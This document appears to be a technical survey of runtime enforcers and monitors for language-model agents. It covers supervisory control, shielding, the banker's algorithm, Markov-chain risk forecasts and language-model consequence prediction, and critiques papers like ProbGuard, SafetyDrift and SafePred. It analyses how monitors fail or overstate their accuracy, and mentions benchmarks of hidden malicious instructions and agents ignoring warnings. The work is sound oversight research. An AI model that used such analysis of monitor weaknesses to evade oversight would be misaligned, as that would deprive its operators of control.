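In practice, size was the first obstacle. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have about ten million states. Events that the supervisor cannot observe cause a deeper problem, because it has to allow for every history that fits what it has observed. In general, there is then no single best supervisor. If complaints go to a mailbox that the enforcer does not monitor, it has to allow for the possibility before every read that a complaint is already open.

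*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to language-model agents and treats tool results and human decisions as uncontrollable. Gu and Zhu find that a stricter supervisor can sometimes hinder an agent less than the maximally permissive one. In a factory, an event that the supervisor disables does not happen. A language-model agent receives an error and may propose the same action again, and each attempt uses another call to the model. If an agent tends to make forbidden proposals in a certain situation, a stricter supervisor that keeps it out of that situation can prevent many of these calls. Gu and Zhu prove that there is no limit to how much worse the maximally permissive supervisor can be by this measure.

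Their example is an agent that releases software after tests, a security scan and a human approval. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the tests and the scan run in either order. Requiring the scan first is better only if the probability that the agent requests a premature release once the tests are done is above 43/60, or about 72%. A wrong estimate of that probability doesn't make the system unsafe, because the stricter supervisor only removes options from a supervisor that was already safe.

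### Shields for programs that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it will also try harmful ones unless something prevents it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put an enforcer, called a shield, between the program and its environment. They describe the computation as a game in which, each round, the environment chooses what happens and then the system chooses an action. The system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The shield allows only actions after which the system can still avoid losing, whatever the environment does.

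The motivating example is a car heading for a cliff. The shield has to brake long before the edge, while nothing looks wrong, because past some point braking no longer helps.

In a second example, the learning program opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out per second at all times. The tank must never fill up completely or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

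The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds with the maximum inflow and no outflow would bring the level to 100. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because at 3 litres, three seconds with the valve closed could empty the tank.

Both refusals are based on the worst case. If 1 litre per second had been flowing in and 1 litre out, the level would have stayed at 94, and opening the valve would have been harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that for every action it forbids, there is *some* environment, consistent with the shield's rough model and with everything observed so far, in which the action could lead to a violation that the shield can no longer prevent. The actual tank may not be that environment, so a shield with a rough model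 can refuse a good deal of harmless behaviour and still interfere "minimally" in this sense.

If the environment does something the model excludes, the computation counts this as a win for the system. The shield's guarantee then no longer applies, much as when the rover monitor returns "rejected".

A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. For a language-model agent, the first option would mean hiding the tool for reading records whenever a read is unsafe. This could avoid the repeated proposals that Gu and Zhu worry about, although the agent would not learn why the tool had disappeared.

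### The last step that the enforcer can refuse

When the step that breaks a rule is uncontrollable, an enforcer that can only refuse actions has to act earlier. Let W be the set of states from which uncontrollable events alone can produce a violation. A session that starts outside W can enter it only through a controllable action, because if an uncontrollable event led into W, the state before that event would already belong to W. This controllable action is the last step at which a refusal can rule out the violation. If the enforcer allows it, avoiding the violation depends on luck or on the agent acting in time.

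Suppose again that the mail server sends a queued message a minute later, and that rule 1 is the only rule. Once the message is in the queue, the enforcer's last chance to prevent a violation is to stop the agent from reading the record. It only has to do so until the message has gone, because reading is harmless after that. If the agent reads the record first, the enforcer has to stop it from queueing the message.

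Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, worked this distinction into the theory of enforcement in 2012. Schneider's original account already noted that halting a program does not stop the clock. Basin and colleagues treat each tick of the clock as an event that the enforcer can only observe, and compare two rules:

- After a failed login attempt, nobody may log in for three time units.
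- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units.

Both rules are safety properties, but an enforcer can uphold only the first. It can refuse a login that would break the first rule, but it can't prevent the clock tick that would break the second.

Their general condition is that every violating session has a beginning that no continuation can repair and that ends with a controllable action. The full characterisation also requires that a program can decide which sequences begin permitted sessions, and that the empty session complies. For a policy given as a finite automaton, a program can check whether an enforcer exists, although the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the policy is given as an automaton with a stack, which can express a rule such as "after a failure, undo all steps in reverse order", no algorithm can decide the question in every case.

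Basin and colleagues also require the enforcer not to interfere with any compliant session, so their answer differs from that of supervisory control. The support agent's two rules imply, among other things, that nobody may open a complaint after the agent has read a record. If customers open the complaints, Basin and colleagues would call this prohibition unenforceable. The enforcer would have to allow the read, because the session complies if no complaint follows, and it could not stop a later complaint. Ramadge and Wonham's method returns an enforcer that refuses every read, even though this blocks some compliant sessions. Whether a policy is enforceable therefore depends on whether the enforcer may block sessions that would have complied.

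Sometimes the better solution is to add a step that the enforcer can refuse. In Gu and Zhu's example, an incident can freeze all software releases at any moment. If a release goes live automatically after the agent starts the rollout, it may go live during a freeze, so the enforcer would have to refuse every rollout. Gu and Zhu show that safe deployment needs a step that the enforcer can refuse after the rollout has started. In a two-phase rollout, the agent can start the first phase freely, and the enforcer can refuse the second if a freeze has begun in the meantime.

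### Delaying a step

In *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*, Renard, Falcone and colleagues extend enforcers that hold steps back and release them later, so that they also handle events they cannot control. In their example, an authenticated user may write to a shared storage device unless it is locked, and somebody else decides when to lock and unlock it. If a write arrives while the device is locked, the enforcer stores it and releases it after the device is unlocked.

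This changes the order of events, so Renard and colleagues drop the usual requirement that a correct output be a prefix of the input. Instead, they require that controllable actions keep their order among themselves and that uncontrollable events pass through at once. They also accept that an enforcer may be unable to guarantee the rule at first. If someone locks the device before the user has authenticated, the rule is broken for good, but if the user authenticates first, the enforcer can uphold it from then on, whatever happens next.

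Their method distinguishes between states in which the enforcer can safely wait and states that it can only pass through. If the enforcer releases several stored actions at once, no outside event can come between them, so it can pass through a state where waiting would be unsafe. The same idea would help the support agent. R is dangerous only because a complaint may arrive while the session is in that state. If the software can read a record, file it in an internal archive and close the session as one operation, no complaint can arrive in between, and the enforcer can allow the read. This does not work if the language model has to process the record before it selects the next action.

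### Doing what is owed

If a policy requires an action by a deadline, an enforcer can prevent a violation only by performing the missing action itself, not by refusing or delaying other actions.

Whether it can do so depends on the action. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by whether a monitor can block them and whether it can add them. They count sending an e-mail as an action that a monitor can block but cannot add. For the support agent, the four combinations could look like this:

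| | The enforcer can perform it | The enforcer cannot perform it |
|---|---|---|
| **The enforcer can block it** | sending a standard acknowledgement | sending a reply written for the customer |
| **The enforcer cannot block it** | letting time pass before a tool call | a customer's complaint |

*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, a tool that enforces rules with deadlines in this way. One of its test policies is based on the right to erasure in the European Union's data protection law. The formal rule requires the system to delete a user's data within 30 days of the user's request. WhyEnf can only observe the request, but it can order the deletion. If a user asks on day 10 and the system hasn't deleted the data by day 40, WhyEnf has it deleted before day 41 begins.

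The enforcer can intervene at three moments. Before an action that it can block, such as using someone's data without consent, it can stop the action or add others. After an event that it can only observe, it can add a corrective action. And before every tick of the clock it can act on its own initiative, even if the system has reported nothing. Hublet and colleagues call this acting "in the nick of time", and it works only if the enforcer is fast enough. If t is the time between two ticks, they require

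t > δ(system) + 2 · δ(communication) + δ(enforcer),

where each δ is a worst-case delay. With one tick per second, a system that needs 0.3 seconds, an enforcer that needs 0.2 and a connection that takes 0.1 seconds each way add up to 0.7 seconds, which is fast enough.

WhyEnf accepts an obligation of this kind only if it has a finite deadline. "Delete the data eventually" never requires the enforcer to act at a particular time. Rule 2 has no deadline in hours, but the end of the session can serve as one if the enforcer learns of it while it can still act.

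The enforcer cannot get the support agent out of D by performing the owed action itself, because an outside message from the enforcer would also break rule 1. The company could exempt from rule 1 a fixed text such as "we have received your complaint", which cannot leak anything from the record, and count it as an answer under rule 2. The enforcer could then send this text before closing any session with an open complaint. D would no longer be dead, so the enforcer could allow every read instead of refusing them all. The customer would get a rather uninformative reply, and the company would have to decide whether that is worse than an agent that can never look at a record.

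A mistaken action can also do more harm than a mistaken refusal. If someone forges a deletion request, an enforcer that carries it out on day 40 destroys data that nobody may be able to restore. Hublet and colleagues prove that WhyEnf's output complies with the policy for the class of rules it accepts, but that it leaves compliant behaviour unchanged only for a smaller class. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties (2026)* extends the approach to systems that combine software with continuous physical processes. Its enforcer may suppress, delay or insert events, but may not insert any while the existing output remains compliant.

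Guards for language-model agents mostly lack this ability so far. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents the rule system FORGE and lists obligations with deadlines as a future extension, because FORGE's policy language has no built-in notion of time.

### The banker's algorithm

Refusing a harmless request because of what might follow is an old idea in computing. In the 1960s the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described what is now called the banker's algorithm, a method for sharing a limited resource such as memory or tape drives. Each program declares in advance the most it will need, borrows units as it runs, and returns them all when it finishes. If two programs each hold some units and wait for more than are left, neither can finish.

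Before it grants a request, the algorithm assumes that every program will claim its full maximum. It then checks whether the programs could still finish in some order, each using the units that earlier ones have returned. If not, the request has to wait.

Suppose there are 10 units. Program A holds 5 and may claim up to 9, program B holds 1 and may claim up to 8, and 4 are free. B asks for one more:

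| | Free | A may still claim | B may still claim | Can both be sure to finish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the request | 4 | 4 | 7 | yes: A takes 4, finishes and returns 9, which is enough for B |
| if B gets one unit | 3 | 4 | 6 | no: 3 units are not enough for A or for B |

The algorithm refuses B's request, although a unit is free and B is well within its limit. But suppose A actually needs only 3 more units. After B had received its unit, A could have taken the remaining 3, finished and returned 8, which would have been more than enough for B to finish too. B waited only because A had declared 9 instead of 8.

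An understated claim is worse. If A declares 8 units but turns out to need 9, the algorithm grants B's request, A takes the last 3 units and still needs one more, and both programs are stuck. Everyone therefore has a reason to declare too much, which makes other programs' requests wait.

For the support agent, "a complaint may arrive at any time" is a claim of this kind. It makes the enforcer refuse every read, and it may well be overstated. If the web form is closed at night, the company can add this to the model so that the enforcer can allow reads in night sessions that end before the form reopens. The company could also help the enforcer identify harmless reads by closing the form to a customer while the agent is working on that customer's record, or by sending new complaints to a different agent that has read nothing.

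A company may also go ahead on the assumption that no complaint will come. The contracts of Xiao and colleagues allow for this by separating what the agent must guarantee from what it may assume about its environment. If the environment permanently breaks an assumption, the contract counts as idle instead of failed. The log then correctly shows that the agent did not cause the problem, but the customer still has no answer.

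A worst-case method can rule out a complaint after a read only if something prevents one from arriving, such as the complaint form being closed. It is not enough that such complaints were rare in past sessions.

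## Can the probability of a later violation be estimated from past runs?

When customers can complain (o) at any time, a worst-case enforcer never lets the support agent read a confidential record (r), however rare complaints are. In the company's logs, a complaint may follow only one read in a hundred. If the company accepts that risk, it needs an enforcer that takes the frequency of complaints into account.

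Several systems for language-model agents estimate the probability of a later violation with a Markov chain, a model that moves between a fixed set of states with a fixed probability for each move. They estimate the move probabilities from recorded runs, compute how likely the current session is to reach a violation, and intervene when that likelihood passes a threshold.

### From logs to a forecast

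For the support agent, the method has five steps:

1. Describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts. Two are enough here: is a complaint open, and has the agent read a record? Their combinations give the states S (neither), O (complaint open), R (record read) and D (both). Two more states represent sessions that have ended, one for those within the policy and one for violations.
2. Count what happened next in the logs. Suppose they contain 2,000 steps from R. In 1,880 of them the session ended within the policy, in 100 the agent read another record, and in 20 a customer complained.
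3. Turn the counts into probabilities: 94%, 5% and 1%.
4. Compute the risk. Let x be the probability that a session in R ends in a violation. A session in D always does, so x = 0.94 × 0 + 0.05 × x + 0.01 × 1, which gives x = 0.01 / 0.95, or about 1.05%.
5. Compare the risk with the threshold. If the threshold is 5%, the enforcer allows the read.

In general, let P(q, q′) be the probability of moving from state q to state q′. The risk x(q) is 1 for a violation, 0 for a session that has ended within the policy, and for every other state

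x(q) = Σ P(q, q′) · x(q′), summed over all next states q′.

A program can estimate the risk of a violation within the next h steps by starting with a risk of 1 for violations and 0 for everything else, then applying the same sum h times. It can do this before the session starts, so the enforcer only has to look up a number.

Raw counts cause trouble when something rare has not happened yet. If the logs contain only 50 steps from R and no complaint among them, the estimated risk is zero, although a complaint is clearly possible. Wang and Sun (2025), in *PRO2GUARD*, therefore use Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number α to the count of every possible move:

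P(i, j) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + α · kᵢ).

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. With α = 1 and three possible next states, the estimate for a complaint becomes 1/53, or about 1.9%. Impossible moves, such as a broken plate becoming whole again, keep a probability of zero.

Wang and Sun's system, called ProbGuard in the 2026 revision of their paper, was built partly for household robots. In one example, the danger is a microwave running with a metal fork inside. ProbGuard tracks whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. From the recorded runs, it estimates the risk at 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. With a threshold of 5%, ProbGuard intervenes at that point, before the robot switches the microwave on.

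The robot can still take the fork out, so the violation is likely but avoidable. By the same estimate, about two in three runs that get this far never become dangerous, so stopping them all would be over-blocking in most cases.

ProbGuard also checks the state only after an action has taken place. The robot can still remove a fork at that point, but if the support agent has already read a confidential record, the check would be too late. An enforcer for the support agent would have to look up the risk of the state that a proposed action leads to before allowing the action.

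### What a few facts leave out

The calculation relies on the Markov assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. This assumption lets a program pool all visits to R, whatever came before them.

Suppose a fifth of the steps from R occur while a customer is waiting and the rest occur during internal audits. A complaint follows 5% of the steps with a customer waiting and none of the audit steps. The average is 1%, which is wrong for both groups. An enforcer with a 3% threshold allows every read, including those with a customer waiting, and one with a 0.5% threshold refuses every read, including those for audits. A third fact, whether a customer is waiting, would separate the two cases.

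Each yes-or-no fact added to the state description can double the number of states. Ten facts give up to 1,024 states, and the counts for all of them have to come from the same logs. A detailed description therefore leaves too few examples of each state, but using fewer facts hides differences between sessions.

At the coarse end, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's latest activity as the state. On twelve public collections of agent runs, this gives between 7 and 43 states, so most states have plenty of observations. This would be too coarse for the support agent. The last action is r in both the session o, r and the session r, so both would get the same risk, although the first can no longer end within the policy.

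*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a program, TraceToChain, that checks part of the assumption against the data. It fits two chains, one in which the next state depends only on the current state and one in which it also depends on the state before. The second always fits the data at least as well because it has more adjustable numbers, so TraceToChain compares the two with the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty for each additional number. It keeps the simpler chain only if the improvement in fit is smaller than the penalty. Another test compares how long real runs take to finish with how long the chain takes. If either test fails, the paper recommends dividing the runs into groups before pooling the counts.

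Even a chain that passes such tests describes how the agent behaved in the recorded runs, and a new language model may behave differently with the same tools. Cho and colleagues trained predictors of task failure on one model's runs and tested them on another's. Given a randomly chosen failed run and a randomly chosen successful one, the predictors assigned the higher risk to the failed run 88% of the time on average for the model that supplied the training runs and 79% for other models. Guessing would give 50%. The forecasts carry over to some extent, but a company that changes its model should probably collect new runs.

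The enforcer also changes the data. Once it refuses risky reads, the logs no longer show how those sessions would have ended, so the company can't use them to check whether the refusals were right.

### How many runs are enough?

Wang and Sun use a known result on Markov chains to determine when a forecast is reliable. The guarantee has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated risk is within ε of the true one". For a single move with estimated probability p, the number n of recorded steps from its starting state must satisfy

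n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (|1/2 − p| − 2ε/3)²],

where δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. In an example from the 2025 version, the chain has ten states, ε is 0.05, δ is 0.01 and p is 0.2. The formula then requires about 1,087 steps from that state, so 400 are not enough.

This only limits the error in single moves, and small errors in those can produce a large error in the forecast. Suppose a car remains in the same state in 9,998 out of 10,000 steps, crashes in one, and gets past the danger in one. The true risk of a crash is 50%, because the two outcomes are equally likely. If the estimates are 0.5 per 10,000 for crashing and 1.5 for getting past the danger, each is off by only 0.00005, but the predicted risk falls to 25%.

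The conditioning number, B, measures how strongly a chain magnifies such errors. In the revised version, a guarantee that covers a whole family of properties multiplies the required number of steps by (1.1 · B)². For the household tasks, B ranged from 1 to 481. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and Sun calculate that between 530 and 100,000 runs are needed.

They used 30 runs per task. For driving, where cars stay in the same state most of the time, B was between ten million and a hundred million. They therefore dropped smoothing and accepted a guarantee that covers only the chance of reaching a violation. That guarantee still requires 185 to 1,016 runs, but they again used 30 per scenario.

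The guarantee therefore does not apply to the monitors Wang and Sun tested. They acknowledge this, and argue that the monitors work in practice with far less data. Thirty runs are few for estimating small risks. If the true rate of violations is 9.5%, there is still a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 runs. The strictest setting in their household tests is supposed to intervene at a predicted risk of 10%, which is close to that rate.

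More runs would also not fix a poor choice of facts. The guarantee assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. If it doesn't, the estimate can be wrong even when it is precise.

### Early warnings in traffic

ProbGuard's results are easy to misread because the meaning of its threshold, θ, changed between versions. In the 2025 version, θ is the predicted risk above which the monitor intervenes. In the revised version, θ is the lowest acceptable chance of staying safe, so raising it now makes the monitor stricter instead of more lenient. For example, θ = 0.9 now means that the monitor intervenes when the risk exceeds 10%.

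Wang and Sun tested the monitor on seven simulated driving scenarios that lead to a collision or a breach of traffic law. The 2025 version gives detection rates for three thresholds. The revised version adds false alarms, measured on safe runs from six kinds of scenario. The table puts the two sets of results side by side:

| Monitor intervenes when the risk exceeds | θ in the revised version | Scenarios with a warning | Time before the violation | False alarms on safe runs |
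|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 | 1 of 7 | 0.35 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23 seconds | 75% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 39 seconds | 100% |

Wang and Sun recommend θ = 0.3 as a practical setting because it gave no false alarms. But if the earlier detection rates still hold, the monitor misses six of the seven violations at this setting and warns of the other about a third of a second ahead. At θ = 0.7 it warns up to 39 seconds ahead, the figure highlighted in the paper's 2025 abstract. But it also raises the alarm in every safe run, so it does no better than a monitor that always raises the alarm.

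The estimates for one scenario, a difficult left turn, suggest why. With nothing in the car's way, the predicted risk of a collision is 42% when the car is moving and 47% when it is almost standing still. The risk is 57% when another road user with priority is ahead. A threshold of 30% therefore sets off the alarm in all three states. The estimates are high because the training runs came from a stress test in which collisions were common, and they differ little because the facts that define the states are weak predictors of how a run will end.

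### Stopping the agent or asking it to reconsider

The household tests also measured the drawbacks of intervening. An agent using GPT-4o-mini carried out tasks in a simulated home. When the predicted risk was too high, ProbGuard either stopped the run or re-prompted the agent with a warning and let it continue. The 2025 version also tested the rule-based AgentSpec, which usually reacts only when a violation is imminent.

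The last column divides the completion rate lost by the reduction in unsafe runs, both in percentage points and compared with no monitor:

| Intervention | Intervenes when the risk exceeds | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completion points lost per point of unsafe runs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| stop (θ = 0.3) | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.91 |
| stop (θ = 0.5) | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.95 |
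| stop (θ = 0.7) | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.10 |
| stop (θ = 0.9) | 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.29 |
| re-prompt (θ = 0.9) | 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.44 |
| AgentSpec | – | 19.79% | 59.38% | 0 |

Stopping runs loses about one completed task for every unsafe run it prevents, and this ratio rises as the threshold is lowered. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% prevents another 2.6 points of unsafe runs but loses another 9.9 points of completed tasks, or 3.8 points lost for each point prevented. Some of these losses may be desirable, because Wang and Sun count a task as completed even if the agent did something unsafe along the way.

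Re-prompting at the same threshold reduces task completion by about a third as much per point as stopping the run does. This makes sense because an agent at high risk can often still finish safely, and stopping the run prevents that. But re-prompting leaves 14% of runs unsafe, compared with 2.6% for stopping, because the agent sometimes ignores the warning or fails to find a safe way to continue.

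Early intervention compares less well with AgentSpec, which halved the rate of unsafe runs without reducing the number of completed tasks. Stopping at a predicted risk of 50% or 70% prevented fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec and completed fewer tasks. Re-prompting prevented 5.7 points more unsafe runs than AgentSpec but lost 11.6 points of completed tasks, about two for each point gained. The table in the revised version omits AgentSpec.

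ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec when both stopped the agent, because it ended bad runs sooner. Looking up a stored risk took less than 50 milliseconds, even with 32 states.

These tests cover one small model and one set of simulated tasks. How well an agent responds to a warning depends a good deal on the model, so the re-prompting result may not hold for stronger agents.

### Five levels of risk

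In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) apply the same idea to office tasks, which are closer to the support agent's work. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment, ten in each of four categories: data handling, research and communication, system administration, and code debugging. This produced 357 runs, averaging 8.3 steps each.

After each step, SafetyDrift records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether the latest action can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A run counts as violated if the agent has accessed sensitive data, has used the network, and takes an action that it cannot undo.

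The estimated probabilities for the next step, from 285 training runs, are:

| From | to safe | to mild | to elevated | to critical | to violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | .54 | .32 | .14 | – | – |
| mild | – | .74 | .13 | .00 | .13 |
| elevated | – | – | .81 | .12 | .07 |
| critical | – | – | – | .93 | .07 |
| violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

A run at "mild" can reach a violation within two steps in three ways. It can go there directly (.13), stay at "mild" and then go there (.74 × .13), or move to "elevated" and then go there (.13 × .07). The total is

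.13 + .74 × .13 + .13 × .07 = .13 + .096 + .009 ≈ .24,

so the risk is about 24%. The route through "critical" is too rare to matter. Over five steps, the risk from "mild" rises to 46%.

The five-step risk from "critical" is oddly low, at only 30%. Dhodapkar and Pishori give two reasons. At each step, a run at "mild" has a 13% chance of going straight to a violation, while a run at "critical" has a 93% chance of staying there. "Mild" also occurs disproportionately in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while "critical" occurs in all four categories. The single chain mixes different kinds of task, just as the state R in the earlier example mixes audits with waiting customers.

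They therefore fitted a separate chain for each category. In communication tasks, the risk of a violation within five steps is 85% starting from the "mild" level and 97% starting from "elevated". In data handling, it is between 56% and 67% from every level, and in the two technical categories it is always below 5%.

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a level a "point of no return" if the five-step risk exceeds 85%. An agent at such a level can still stop, or finish without a violation. The estimate means only that agents in the recorded runs rarely did. The term is literally true only of a bad prefix, because every way of continuing from one ends in a violation.

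The Markov assumption fails a formal test here. The current level alone predicts the next one correctly in 75% of cases, the last two levels in 82%, and the last three in 84%. But a monitor using the last two levels detected exactly the same share of violations, with the same share of false alarms, as one using only the current level.

The labels may be a bigger problem, because they depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote. If an agent reads customer records and e-mails a summary with every personal detail removed, SafetyDrift counts this as a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks, where all 100 runs were labelled violations. Many of those tasks ask the agent to write to someone about material it has read, so some of the "violations" may be the agent doing what it was asked to do.

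The levels also don't record the order of events. Suppose the support agent answers a complaint, reads a confidential record, and then permanently deletes a temporary file. This complies with rule 1, since no message follows the read. But it is a violation under SafetyDrift's definitions, because the agent has used the network, accessed sensitive data and done something irreversible.

### A chain in which no task ever ends

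According to the paper's abstract, every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This conclusion follows from how the chain is set up, and would have followed from almost any data.

In SafetyDrift's chain, "violated" is the only state a run cannot leave. The chain has no state for a finished task, so a run that has not yet violated a policy always takes another step. At "critical", for example, each step has a 7% chance of a violation. The chance of having avoided one is 48% (.93¹⁰) after 10 steps and below 3% after 50, and it keeps falling towards zero.

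If "violated" can be reached from each of the other four levels, the probability of eventually reaching it is 1 from all of them, whatever the transition probabilities. To show this, let Q be the table of probabilities for moves among those four levels, and let R be the column of probabilities for moves from them to "violated". The standard formula for the probability of ending in "violated" is (I − Q)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of the full table adds up to 1, so R equals (I − Q)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. The formula then gives (I − Q)⁻¹(I − Q)**1** = **1**.

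In the data, 171 of the 357 runs finished without a violation. If a run at "critical" also had, say, a 10% chance of finishing at each step, the chance of an eventual violation would be 7/(7 + 10), or 41%. Dhodapkar and Pishori concede that an eventual violation is certain only for agents that run forever, and that real agents stop when they finish their tasks. They rely instead on forecasts with a limited horizon. These are more sensible but have a milder form of the same problem, because a five-step forecast assumes that the run will last at least five more steps.

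The chain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* avoids this with two final states, one for success and one for failure. The chance of failure is (I − Q)⁻¹R₋, where R₋ contains only the moves to failure, and it is below 1 from any state that can also lead to success. On seven sets of controlled traces, the predicted share of runs that had succeeded after a given number of steps was always within 5.3 percentage points of the share in held-out runs. Because the traces were controlled, this result mainly shows that the method can recover a chain when one exists. Tests on raw runs from agent benchmarks are still to come.

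### A rule that looks only at the kind of task

SafetyDrift's main result comes from 72 test runs, 38 with a violation and 34 without. With a separate chain for each category, the monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. A filter that looked for risky tools and data did even worse.

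The paper also lists how many runs in each category ended in a violation:

| Category | Runs | With a violation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| system administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

A much simpler monitor could flag every run in the first two categories and none in the other two, without examining any steps. It would catch 180 of the 186 violating runs (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe ones (11.7%).

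The test set was about a fifth of all runs, chosen to keep the same proportions of categories and outcomes. It should therefore contain about 36 violating and 4 safe runs from the first two categories. The simple monitor would then catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same rates as SafetyDrift.

This comparison is arithmetic on the published counts and does not appear in the paper. It doesn't prove that SafetyDrift flagged the same runs, but the category chains make this likely. Dhodapkar and Pishori find that a threshold of about 40% to 50% works well. The five-step risk in data handling is above 50% from every level, so such a threshold flags every run in that category. In the two technical categories the risk is below 5%, so it flags no runs there. Flagging by category would also explain why remembering an additional level made no difference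 to the monitor's results.

The evaluation therefore lacks a baseline monitor that uses only the category. The language-model judges and the keyword filter are weaker baselines because they were not given each category's violation rate. A good test would check whether the monitor can distinguish the 80 violating runs from the 20 safe ones in data handling, the only category with a substantial number of both outcomes. The test runs also came from the same 40 tasks as the training runs, so the results do not show how well the forecasts work on new tasks.

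SafetyDrift might still be useful because it flags runs later. It usually flags a run when the run reaches "mild", which lets the agent do some of the work first, whereas the simple rule would flag the run before it starts. But Dhodapkar and Pishori applied the monitor to recorded runs and never let it intervene, so nobody knows how many tasks the agent would still have completed.

High base rates can also make other monitors look better than they are. Cho and colleagues tested one on a coding agent that failed 84% of its tasks. The monitor raises an alarm when the agent keeps looping, on average about a third of the way through the run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904. They report that flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

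They therefore also report the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, a measure that a high failure rate does not inflate. A quarter of the way through the run, this was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the early steps contain some information about how a run will end, but an enforcer that stopped runs on this evidence alone would also stop many that were going to succeed.

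## Can a language model foresee where an action will lead?

A Markov chain reduces a session to a few facts that somebody chose beforehand. A language model can read the whole session, and its training text describes many consequences that no company would think to list. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was setting up a software project and tried to change the version of Python that the operating system uses. The change looks like a routine upgrade, but it can break other programs that depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. An automaton can predict this only if someone has written the dependencies into it.

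Enforcers can get a forecast from a language model in several ways:

- A model describes what a proposed action will lead to and judges whether that outcome breaks a rule.
- The agent's own model continues the session several times as a simulation, and a program checks each continuation against a formal rule.
- A classifier reads the session so far and gives it a risk score.

A language model's description of an action mostly covers what the action will do to files, accounts and other programs, while simulated continuations mostly cover what the agent will do next. A risk score mixes both kinds of prediction, although what an agent tends to do can never make a violation unavoidable.

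### Describing the consequences

SafePred guards agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action, a language model receives the task, the agent's plan, the screen contents as text, up to seven recent steps, the safety rules and the proposed action. It then writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen and a long-term forecast of whether the action will bring the task closer to completion, hinder later steps or do something irreversible.

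Chen and colleagues avoid simulating the session step by step because they consider such simulations unreliable. If its errors are independent, a model that predicts each step correctly 80% of the time gets six steps in a row right only about 26% of the time.

The model also lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns this list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent does not carry out the action. It receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts. Suppose the support agent wants to read a record (r) while a complaint (o) is open. A good forecast would be that the agent could no longer send the customer a message (m) afterward, and the advice would be to answer the complaint before reading the record.

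One of SafePred's rules, which has little to do with safety, prohibits actions that are irrelevant to the task or work against it. SafePred therefore also intervenes when an agent keeps repeating an action that changes nothing, so it can raise success rates just by keeping the agent on the task.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. They took 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark that covers both hidden malicious instructions and the agent's own mistakes, and 84 from WASP, which covers only hidden instructions on web pages. The table also includes HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against rules without forecasting their consequences:

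| Guard | OS-Harm: within the rules | OS-Harm: completed within the rules | WASP: within the rules | WASP: completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 23.0% | 92.9% | 67.9% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 34.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

Very little of this improvement involves delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classify 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as tasks that could lead an agent to write insecure code. The agent stayed within the rules in 41 of them without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. It completed 11 of the 44 (25%) with SafePred and 10 without a guard. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks, and 24 of the 35 completed tasks were among the 56 short-term ones.

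The large gains are on hidden instructions, which are usually already in the agent's context when it is about to follow them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks barely cover delayed harm, so those benchmarks offer little opportunity to show whether forecasting helps.

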